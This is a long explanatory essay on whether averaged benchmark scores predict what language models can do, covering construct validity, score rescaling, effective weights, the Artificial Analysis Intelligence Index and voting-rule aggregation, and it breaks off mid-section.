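# Benchmark averages as forecasts of what a language model can do

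## Aggregate benchmark scores and what people infer from them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code or summarise a document. Developers cannot tell from its design how well it will do any of these things, so they test it. The standard test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, so developers and outside testers run a model through many of them and often average the results. Readers take that average as a measure of the model's general capability and as a forecast of how it will do on work that no benchmark covers.

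Buyers who choose a model before seeing it do the job rely on benchmark scores to predict how well it will do. Legislators now rely on a similar inference. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points to Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2025. The article classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and lists benchmarks among the tools for assessing whether it does.

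### Items, benchmarks and suites

A benchmark is a collection of hundreds or thousands of items, each a single question or problem with a way of marking the answer. For example, one item in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of school and professional knowledge, asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The model gets the point only if it picks 76. The benchmark's metric is the rule that turns the marked answers into a number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

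A suite is a collection of benchmarks whose results are reported together. An aggregate score is one number computed from a model's scores on the suite, most often the plain mean. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models, usually by that number. A benchmark can itself be a suite. MMLU consists of 57 subject tests and its overall score is their average, but people also use that average as a single score in larger averages.

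### How the average became the headline

Averaging scores across tasks took hold as a habit with *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), which gathered nine English sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. Most language systems of the time handled one task each. GLUE was meant to encourage systems that carry what they learn from one task to the next, so it made sense to reward doing well on all nine. The leaderboard ranked systems by the unweighted average of their task scores, although this mixed different kinds of quantity. Several scores were accuracies, while the grammar score was a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

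GLUE remained a hard test for about a year. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for people without special training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) responded with eight harder tasks but kept the single average. It weighted the tasks equally because it lacked "a fair criterion" for deciding how much each should count. The paper also reports that, although the GLUE average had passed the human level, systems still did much worse than people on a closely related test. On GLUE's separate diagnostic set of hand-built sentence pairs, which was not part of the average, systems reached 0.42 on a scale where people scored 0.80.

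*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which shifted the emphasis from language to knowledge with 15,908 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, compared with 34.5% for crowd workers with no special expertise and 25% for guessing. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, so a chemistry student who relied on the average would have overestimated the model, whose chemistry answers were barely better than guesses.

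BIG-bench was the largest collaboration of its kind in 2022, when 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks. Its organisers rescaled the scores on each task so that 0 meant poor performance and 100 very good performance, and the best models of the day averaged under 20, as *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. *InstructEval* (2023) notes the drawback that this rescaling requires human experts to decide what counts as poor and excellent performance on each task.

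Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), found that models had published results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tests on average, and that some prominent models had no tests in common, which left no common set of scores to average. The team ran 30 models through 16 core tests under uniform conditions, raising coverage to 96%, and recorded up to seven metrics on each test, including toxicity and efficiency. They did not combine the results into a single score because they doubted that any method could suit everyone's preferences. They left that question to later work, though they granted that single numbers are useful in the way that GDP is. HELM later ranked models anyway, first by mean win rate (how often a model beats the others) and then, on its HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025, by mean score, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*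 (2026).

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models anyone can download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was the standard reference for comparing them. More than two million people visited it in ten months. By then models had matched the human baseline on several of its benchmarks, and Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a second version based on the average of six harder benchmarks. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with an average of 36.67. It scored 4.92 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on a scale where guessing earns zero. The version of the model from before it was trained to follow instructions scored 19.67 on GPQA. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating over 11,000 models. Other composite scores are now used instead, including the Intelligence Index from the testing firm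 Artificial Analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates statistically from dozens of benchmarks.

### Three claims from one number

When somebody says that model A averages 49 and model B averages 44, the listener may come away with any of these beliefs:

- A did better than B on these tests.
- A is more capable than B in general.
- A will do better than B on some task that nobody has tested.

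Call them the record, the capability claim and the forecast. Only the record follows from the numbers.

The original MMLU results already contain a case where the record is right and the other two are wrong. GPT-3 did not have the highest average in that paper. UnifiedQA did, with 48.9% to GPT-3's 43.9%, at less than a tenth of the size. UnifiedQA was a specialist: its developers had taken an existing model and trained it further on older sets of questions and answers. It really did answer more of the MMLU questions correctly. But it had learned to return short answers, and anyone who asked both systems for a one-page letter would have found GPT-3 far ahead. The five-point lead came from practice at the format of the test, and the format did not carry over to letters. (A model that has seen the test questions during training can produce the same pattern in a more extreme form.)

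A model with a lower average may be the better choice for a particular job. That is not evidence against the claim that a model with a higher average is more capable across the whole range of jobs.

### What the inference needs

To get from the record to the forecast by way of the capability claim, one has to grant four premises.

1. *The scores can meaningfully be combined.* Averaging an accuracy with a correlation assumes that a point on one is worth a point on the other. It matters in practice. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, re-ranked the GLUE leaderboard with voting rules that look only at the order of the systems on each task, and the human baseline rose by as many as 13 places.
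2. *The scores share a common cause worth calling general capability.* If models that do well on one benchmark do well on the rest because of something they have in common, the average is an estimate of that something. If the benchmarks measure unrelated skills, an average still exists, as it does for a person's height and shoe size and bank balance, but it describes nothing in particular.
3. *That cause also governs the untested task.* An insurer who wants claims sorted may depend mostly on how a model copes with forty-page attachments, and general capability may have only a modest bearing on that.
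4. *The relation still holds for new models, including models whose developers trained them with the suite in view.* All the evidence about what averages go along with comes from models that already exist. A developer who works to raise the average may find ways of doing so that leave the underlying capability where it was.

A forecaster who knows how earlier models did on a task can avoid the second premise by fitting the relation between average and task directly, without any view about what causes it. This is a respectable method, but it requires results on the task from a good number of models. It also depends even more on the fourth premise, because a fitted relation with no causal explanation gives no indication of when it will stop holding. For a task with no track record, a common cause is the main reason to expect a benchmark average to predict performance.

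The evidence on each premise is of a different kind, and the sections below take the premises in this order.

### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) challenged the second premise early, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms follow no plan, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", opens onto the street. Raji and colleagues criticised GLUE and ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. They argued that a dataset is finite and comes from particular people and sources, so it cannot stand for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" as such. In their view, a test of a general ability should use tasks chosen from a theory of that ability, but the tasks they found were ones that happened to be convenient.

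The SuperGLUE paper reports that a public call for tasks drew about 30 proposals, many of which were rejected because of licensing, awkward formats or because existing systems already did too well on them. Raji and colleagues attribute this process to GLUE, but the passage they quote is from the SuperGLUE paper. Their examples of what followed include Microsoft's announcement in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, which the company called a milestone "toward general AI". They also repeat machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff's 2012 objection to averaging accuracies, which is that the same gain in accuracy can mean very different things on different datasets. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for telling irises apart, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom would want 99%.

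The museum argument in "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" shows that no benchmark suite is complete and that adding tests won't make it so. It doesn't show that an average score can't forecast how a model will do on other tasks. An opinion poll reaches a tiny part of the electorate and still predicts the rest tolerably well, because the pollster draws the sample at random. Suites aren't random samples of tasks, so their averages can forecast performance elsewhere only if a common cause affects both. Finding out whether there is one requires analysing data, which the paper did not set out to do. The paper doesn't deny that benchmarks are useful, but it favours having each one test only a concrete, well-defined task.

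### Kinds of validity

Raji and colleagues framed their objection in terms from psychology. A construct is a quantity that people can't observe directly and must infer from test results, such as extraversion in a person or general capability in a model. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence of construct validity, three of which are relevant here.

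Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree. Kearns uses two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

Discriminant validity means that tests of the same ability agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else. If MATH scores track scores on history trivia as closely as they track FrontierMath scores, the two math benchmarks may well be measuring something, but there is no evidence that it is mathematics. The more uniformly all benchmarks rise together, the stronger the case for a single general quantity, and the weaker the case that a "reasoning" or "coding" score measures reasoning or coding in particular. Even a very uniform pattern leaves open whether the general quantity is capability or, as Kearns puts it, a mere "benchmark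 performance" attribute.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts a separate outcome that played no part in computing it. A randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, reports a clear failure of predictive validity. Its researchers had volunteers work through medical scenarios with a language model's help, and separately gave the models medical-exam questions on matching topics. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models did better on the exam questions than the volunteers did on the scenarios with the models' help. More damagingly, the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so the exam score did not show where the help would work best. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes such failures to evaluators' unstated assumptions, such as that a tidy exam question resembles a conversation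 with a worried person who leaves things out. It argues that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for good performance in use.

Predictive validity matters most for a forecast. The other two kinds of validity help explain why a score predicts performance and when it might stop doing so.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

Most of the evidence on prediction comes as one of two statistics. Rank correlation says how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). The usual version is Spearman's ρ. For n models with no ties,

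ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models that rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by average and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a new task. Four of them have moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

Two rankings can have a high ρ and still disagree about the top models, which are the ones a buyer is choosing between. *Position* (2026), a paper on how far evaluation scores can be trusted over time, ranked 54 models on ten HELM tests, once by their mean score and once by their weakest result. The two rankings had a ρ of 0.89, but one model moved 21 places and the two top fives had no model in common. When a sample runs from very weak to very strong models, the broad order is easy to get right, which raises ρ, but choosing between the leading few is still hard.

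R² is about sizes. It is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Suppose four models score 35, 55, 60 and 70 on a task, and a forecaster had predicted 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mean score is 55, the squared deviations from it add up to 650 and the squared errors to 50, so R² is about 0.92. If every prediction were instead 20 points too high, the order would still be perfect and ρ would be 1, but R² would fall to about −1.5, so guessing 55 for every model would have been much more accurate. These predictions would still be useful for picking the better of two models, but not for deciding whether a model is good enough.

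The same arithmetic shows how two fairly strong correlations combine into a weaker one. Suppose the average has an ordinary correlation of 0.8 with general capability, and capability has one of 0.8 with success at the task. If nothing else connects the average to the task, the correlation between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A straight-line forecast then has an R² of about 0.41, which leaves more than half of the variation in the outcome unexplained.

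### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature to see whether people who build benchmarks check what their benchmarks measure. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the benchmark was supposed to capture, the task used to represent it, the metric used to score the task, and the paper's conclusions. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches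 exactly.

Only 53.4% of the 445 papers included any evidence of construct validity, and even an argument that the design captured what users want counted as evidence. About 78% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. This matters for averages because some tasks have few test items. One of SuperGLUE's eight tasks has 146, and it makes up an eighth of the final score. A model that gets 90% of those items right has a standard error of about 2.5 points on that task from sample size alone. By comparison, the celebrated margin by which a model beat the human estimate on GLUE was 1.3 points.

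The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The percentages could shift by a few points if another team did the coding, but a change that small would not make 16% reassuring.

Kearns defends averages by arguing that each benchmark need not be sound, because many flawed measurements of the same thing can add up to a decent one. This works for flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next, which tend to cancel, but averaging does not remove flaws that many benchmarks share. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones, and that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, which marks a right answer wrong if the model words it differently.

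## Combining scores that have different scales

Benchmark makers choose their scales independently, so whoever compiles the average has to convert the scores to a common scale first. Usually more than one conversion is reasonable, and the choice can change which of two models ranks higher.

### A lead that depends on the conversion

A suite might combine a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a set of open-answer mathematics problems, and a series of contests in which judges compare two models' work on the same task. The judges' verdicts are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings gives the probability that one side will beat the other. On the chess scale, a player rated 40 points higher can expect to win about 56% of the time.

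Model A scores 85 on the multiple-choice test and 30 on the mathematics test, and its Elo rating is 1300. Model B scores 75 and 41, and its rating is 1340.

The compiler must first rescale the Elo ratings to a range from 0 to 100. The formula (Elo − 500)/2000 puts a rating of 500 at 0% and a rating of 2500 at 100%. A then scores 40 and B scores 42, and B has the higher average, 52.7 to 51.7.

A model that knows nothing would score 25 on the multiple-choice test by guessing, but close to 0 on the mathematics test. A compiler could correct for this by converting each multiple-choice score s to (s − 25)/75, expressed as a percentage, so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is still 100. This lowers A's score from 85 to 80 and B's from 75 to 66.7, which puts A ahead on the average, 50.0 to 49.9. Because no model is rated anywhere near 2500, a compiler could also lower the top of the Elo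 scale so that it spans 1,000 points instead of 2,000. B then leads again, 63.9 to 63.3.

| Conversion | A's lead, multiple choice | B's lead, mathematics | B's lead, Elo | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test scores, Elo over 2,000 points | 10 | 11 | 2 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
| Corrected for guessing, Elo over 2,000 points | 13.3 | 11 | 2 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Corrected for guessing, Elo over 1,000 points | 13.3 | 11 | 4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |

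Each conversion has a sensible reason, but the rankings reverse because the conversions change the leads in the middle columns. Subtracting 25 from both models' scores doesn't change the gap between them, but dividing by 75 instead of 100 widens it by a third. Halving the Elo range doubles B's lead on Elo. In an arithmetic mean, adding a constant to every model's score on one benchmark never changes the order, while stretching the scale affects the order in the same way as giving that benchmark more weight.

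If A had led on all three benchmarks, no rescaling or reweighting could have put B ahead. The choice of conversion can change the order only when each model beats the other on at least one benchmark, which is common among close rivals and rare between a leading model and one from three years earlier.

### Effective weight

The stated weight of a benchmark is the number by which the compiler multiplies its score. A benchmark can have a large stated weight and still do almost nothing to separate the models. Its effective weight is the share of the differences between aggregate scores that it contributes:

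effective weight of benchmark j = w_j · Cov(s_j, S) / Var(S).

Here w_j is the stated weight of benchmark j, s_j the models' scores on it, and S their aggregate scores. The variance Var(S) measures how widely the aggregate scores spread, and the covariance Cov(s_j, S) measures how much the scores on benchmark j rise and fall with them. The effective weights of all the benchmarks add up to 1 because S is the weighted sum of the s_j.

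If four models score 95, 94, 96 and 95 on an old test and 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a new one, and each test gets half the weight, the old test's effective weight is about 1% and the new test's is about 99%. If all four had scored 95 on the old test, its covariance with the average would be zero. It would add 47.5 points to every average without affecting the models' order.

A test that is too hard, like the saturated old test in this example, does little to separate models in an average. In January 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index added CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. VentureBeat reported that the top model on CritPt scored 11.5%, so any two models' scores on it could differ by at most 11.5 points.

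A benchmark's effective weight depends on which models are being compared. Among this year's leading models the old test counts for 1%, but if the compiler adds a dozen weak models that score between 30 and 70 on it, its effective weight rises sharply. A benchmark's effective weight can even be negative, if the models with high averages tend to do worse on it than the other models. The effective weight of science in a suite described as "one quarter science" therefore depends partly on how much the listed models differ in their science scores.

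### Ten points in different places

A point often represents different amounts of improvement at different places on the same scale, although the worked example assumed otherwise. Going from 40 to 50 on a test cuts a model's errors by a sixth, while going from 85 to 95 cuts them by two thirds. The improvement a point represents also depends on the mix of questions. If twenty questions out of a hundred can be solved with the same trick, a model that learns it gains twenty points at once, and the next twenty may take twenty separate improvements.

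Lewis (2026) argues more generally, in *General capability*, that capability has no natural unit. He asks for an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does. A test score provides such a scale only if it tracks what it measures, and what it measures is nearly identical to what we care about. Both conditions hold for sprinting, where someone who takes twice as long to run 100 metres is about half as fast. They fail for mathematics homework, where a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but nobody would call the first pupil 50% better.

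Only scores near the top of the scale were useful to Wagstaff's mushroom eater. Lewis points out that the bottom of the scale may matter most for other jobs, such as making scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative and anything higher would be a bonus.

Elo ratings are a partial exception, because the same gap in ratings always means the same odds of winning. However, they only measure how likely one model is to beat another. If one model beats another at competitive programming 999 times out of 1,000, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

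Lewis accepts that scores mostly put models in the right order. His objection is strongest against claims about the size of differences, such as that progress has slowed or that a new model is a big leap. It doesn't affect rankings on a single benchmark, but rankings based on an average of several are more vulnerable. In an average, a ten-point gain on one benchmark offsets a ten-point loss on another, which makes sense only if the two differences are comparable in size. Even if they aren't, the average can still forecast well as long as the models differ by much more than the resulting error. When models are only a point or two apart, their order may depend entirely on treating points on different benchmarks as equivalent.

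### Geometric means and standardised scores

The geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. A model that scores 90 and 10 has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, while one that scores 50 and 50 gets 50 either way, so the method favours models without weak spots. Doubling every score on one benchmark raises all the geometric means by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the worked example, B wins under all three conversions, by 50.5 to 46.7, 48.6 to 45.8 and 61.2 to 57.7. Unlike with the arithmetic mean, adding or subtracting a constant can change the order, and correcting for guessing involves subtracting one. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the model's other scores, which makes the method awkward for very hard benchmarks.

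Rofin and colleagues found that ranking systems by arithmetic mean and by geometric mean put the same seven at the top of the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards. The rankings differed further down, and over the full lists their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.56 on GLUE and 0.45 on SuperGLUE.

A standardised score is a model's score minus the mean score of all the models, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Standardising removes the effect of stretching or shifting a benchmark's scale. It also gives a saturated benchmark as much weight as any other, which may be undesirable. In the example with the old and new tests, one extra point on the old test becomes worth about 32 points on the new one. If the old test has 200 questions, two lucky answers are enough to cancel out a large difference in ability.

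Standardising also makes the comparison of two models depend on the other models in the list. If X leads Y by 10 points on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 10, and Y leads X by 6 points on another with a standard deviation of 5, Y has the higher average because its lead is 1.2 standard deviations and X's is 1.0. Suppose several weak models then join the list and do especially badly on the second benchmark, raising its standard deviation to 12. Y's lead there shrinks to 0.5 standard deviations and X moves ahead, though neither model has changed.

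### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis has had to make all of these choices for its Intelligence Index, which is a weighted arithmetic mean. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
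|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Tasks from multi-week business projects, with many source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 10% |
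| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows from several sciences | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with the option of declining to answer | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions from an exam called Humanity's Last Exam | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis converts with the formula from the worked example, (Elo − 500)/2000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The choice of a 2,000-point range affects how much a gap in Elo counts toward the Index. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 85 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this benchmark. Under the current formula and weight, that gap makes a difference of 0.6 points on the Index. With a 1,000-point range, it would make a difference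 of 1.3 points.

The other eight benchmarks produce different kinds of percentages. HLE-Diamond gives a model credit for each right answer, while GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the model meets every criterion, with about 13 criteria per task. A model that independently met each of 13 criteria 90% of the time would pass the task 25% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would pass 51% of the time. A 5-point gain when scoring by criterion would therefore be a 26-point gain when scoring by task. The Index adds these percentages to the other scores without adjusting them.

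Only one component of the Index deals directly with invented facts. It is based on how often a model gives a wrong answer on AA-Omniscience when it could have declined, which the company calls the hallucination rate. One minus that rate counts for 5% of the Index, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. A 10-point gain in accuracy therefore offsets a 20-point rise in the hallucination rate. A publisher of medical leaflets would want hallucination to count for more relative to accuracy, and a novelist might want it to count for less.

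The company chose the weights by judgement. Other indexes estimate them statistically from the scores or base them on the mix of occupations in the economy. One could also set them with developers' incentives in mind. Later sections discuss these three alternatives.

### What changed between versions

In January 2026, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index replaced three older tests (MMLU-Pro, the coding test LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2025 mathematics contest) with CritPt, AA-Omniscience and GDPval-AA, which consists of professional tasks from 44 occupations. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes this as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business ones. Each of the four categories counted for a quarter of the score.

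In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which raised the weight on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps to finish a job, from 25% to 34%. GDPval-AA alone counted for 20%. The company dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because leading models no longer differed enough on it. Version 4.2, released in early September, dropped the science test GPQA for the same reason and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. It also raised the weight on test material that the company keeps private from 20% to 40%, to make the Index harder to game. Version 4.3 followed within the month.

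Version 5.0, in October, again divided the weight into four equal quarters and removed GDPval-AA, which had carried the most weight in June. By then the Index had dropped every test in the June version or replaced it with a new edition. According to the methodology, scores on the new editions of AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam are not directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

Removing problems from a benchmark can stretch its scale, as the new edition of CritPt shows. It has 70 problems, and seven leading models solved 30 of them on all five attempts. The company excluded those 30 from the Index and kept the other 40. This is a sensible way to restore a benchmark's effective weight, since problems that every leading model solves don't help distinguish those models. But it also increases a four-problem lead from 5.7 points to 10.

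### What stays comparable

Scores from two versions of the Index cannot be compared, even for the same model. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the table, records the scores of 7 June, just before version 4.1 replaced 4.0. The company's announcement of 16 June gives the version 4.1 scores.

| Model | 7 June, version 4.0 | 16 June, version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
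| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Opus fell by about 5 points and Gemini by about 11, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 10. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro swapped places. The copy does not list the reasoning settings used for its scores, and a difference in settings could explain that small reversal. It is less likely to explain why Gemini fell about twice as far as Opus.

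Smaller revisions matter less, but the leaders are close together. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the top three laboratories' models at 60, 59 and 57. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that mark some of the answers and updated one benchmark. Most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 51 in July, but Willison (2026) noted that GLM-5.2 was a point ahead by mid-August.

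Comparisons between models are sound within one version, because the company scores every model in it under the same conditions. Models can be compared on a new version only once the company has run the new tests on them. Raschka (2026), who lists Index scores beside the models in his gallery of architectures, found on 2 November that 87 of his 110 entries had a page at Artificial Analysis but only 15 had a version 5.0 total. He stores the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately and does not convert between them.

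Raschka also shows the four category scores beside the total. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which average to 26. Someone choosing a model for office work or for a physics laboratory would do better to ignore the average and use the score for the relevant category.

Artificial Analysis defends its single number on practical grounds. It grants that the Index has limitations and may not apply to every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". A reader can accept that the Index is more useful than other metrics without believing that a point means the same thing throughout. The company also explained its constant revisions in September, saying it had held back updates to keep the Index stable during major launches, then went ahead because the leading models were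 improving so fast that a stable index would have stopped being relevant. This is a fair account of the dilemma, since a fixed suite saturates as models improve, and updating it to keep up breaks the continuity of the record.

### Counting wins instead of points

One way to combine scores that have different scales is to ignore the units and use only the order of the models on each task. The most common method of this kind is the mean win rate, which HELM used at first. It compares each model with every other model once on every task, and a model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Rescaling a task's scores doesn't affect the result, because the models stay in the same order.

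A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, so adding models can reverse a ranking. If X beats Y on tasks 1 and 2 but loses on task 3, and there are no other models, X has a mean win rate of 0.67 and Y has 0.33. If two more models, Z and W, are added that do worse than both on tasks 1 and 2 but land between them on task 3, X stays at 0.67 and Y rises to 0.78.

| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
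|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | X | X | Y |
| 2nd | Y | Y | Z |
| 3rd | Z | Z | W |
| 4th | W | W | X |

X wins 3 comparisons on task 1, 3 on task 2 and none on task 3, or 6 out of 9 (0.67). Y wins 2, 2 and 3, or 7 out of 9 (0.78). Y is now ahead, although X still beats it on two of the three tasks and neither model's answers have changed.

One can defend this outcome. Z and W reveal that X's defeat on task 3 was a heavy one, since two other models fit in the gap, while Y only just missed first place on the other two tasks. In effect the extra models serve as a ruler. But it is a ruler whose marks sit wherever developers happened to submit models, and a company that enters five near-copies of one model adds five marks in the same spot. (Mean win rate does have a point in its favour when developers try to game a leaderboard: *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* found it harder than the average to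 top by training on the tasks.)

Elo ratings can have the same problem because they come from models' results against one another. *Better than Average* (2021) describes it for the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical method on which Elo is based. If B beats A on two of three items, B gets the higher rating. If a new model C then beats B on two of three items but loses to A on two of three, all three models get the same rating. The paper found no such cases in real data once there were more than ten test items, so the problem may be rare in practice. Artificial Analysis guards against such drift by freezing the AA-Briefcase rating it uses in the Index on the day it adds a model. Raschka notes that the rating on the model's page can still change afterwards, and the published parts then no longer add up exactly to the published total.

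### Arrow's theorem

No cleverer way of combining rankings gets rid of the difficulty altogether. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for elections, and Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. When there are at least three models and more than one task, no method of turning the tasks' rankings into a single ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

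- **Universality.** The method produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever the tasks' rankings look like.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every task puts X above Y, so does the combined ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y, and no other model can affect it.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single task whose order always prevails.

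Mean win rate violates the independence condition, as the example with Z and W showed. Comparing each pair of models by which one scores higher on more tasks satisfies independence, but it can produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X.

The theorem covers only methods that start from rankings. An arithmetic mean uses the scores themselves, and it satisfies independence because the averages of X and Y don't depend on any other model's scores. But it requires the sizes of the scores to be comparable, an assumption that the worked example called into question. Zhang and Hardt add that when scales differ a lot, an average can come close to breaking the condition against dictators. For example, averaging raw Elo ratings with percentages would rank models almost exactly as the Elo ratings do.

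In Vote'n'Rank, Rofin and colleagues tested eight voting rules on real leaderboards. Three of the rules award points for position. Plurality counts only first places. The Borda rule awards points in equal steps from last place to first, which produces the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. The Dowdall rule gives 1 point for first place, a half for second, a third for third and so on. The Threshold rule picks the system with the fewest last places, and the Baldwin rule repeatedly eliminates the system with the lowest Borda score. The other three rules use pairwise majorities. The Condorcet rule picks the system that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. Copeland scores each system by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it, and Minimax picks the system whose worst defeat is smallest.

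They tested how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. They started with two random systems from a leaderboard, added the rest one at a time, and repeated this 50 times. On GLUE, with 30 systems, additions changed the existing order about 8 times per run under Borda, about 3 times under Copeland, and never under the arithmetic mean. Minimax was about as stable as Copeland, but it left 21 systems tied, which makes it of little use for a leaderboard. On SuperGLUE, three of the rules ranked the human baseline first, but the arithmetic mean did not.

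They also worked out which SuperGLUE systems could come first under some set of weights, meaning that no rival beat them head to head. Ten of the 22 could. Google's T5 model, for example, came first when two of the scores counted for half each and the others for nothing. The choice of weights therefore greatly affects which system wins, but no set of weights would put any of the other twelve first.

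### Diverse suites and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that something can go wrong, but not how often. Zhang and Hardt measured this on 18 suites, seven that average scores and eleven that use mean win rates. For each suite they computed diversity, which is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, from 0 (all tasks give the same order) to 1 (the tasks agree no more than random orders would). They then searched for the changes that would most disrupt the final ranking without changing the order of the models on any task.

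For suites that average scores, the change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If half the answers on a four-option test are random, a model that scored 85 will score about 55 and one that scored 75 will score about 50. The models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5, which is the reverse of the stretching in the worked example.

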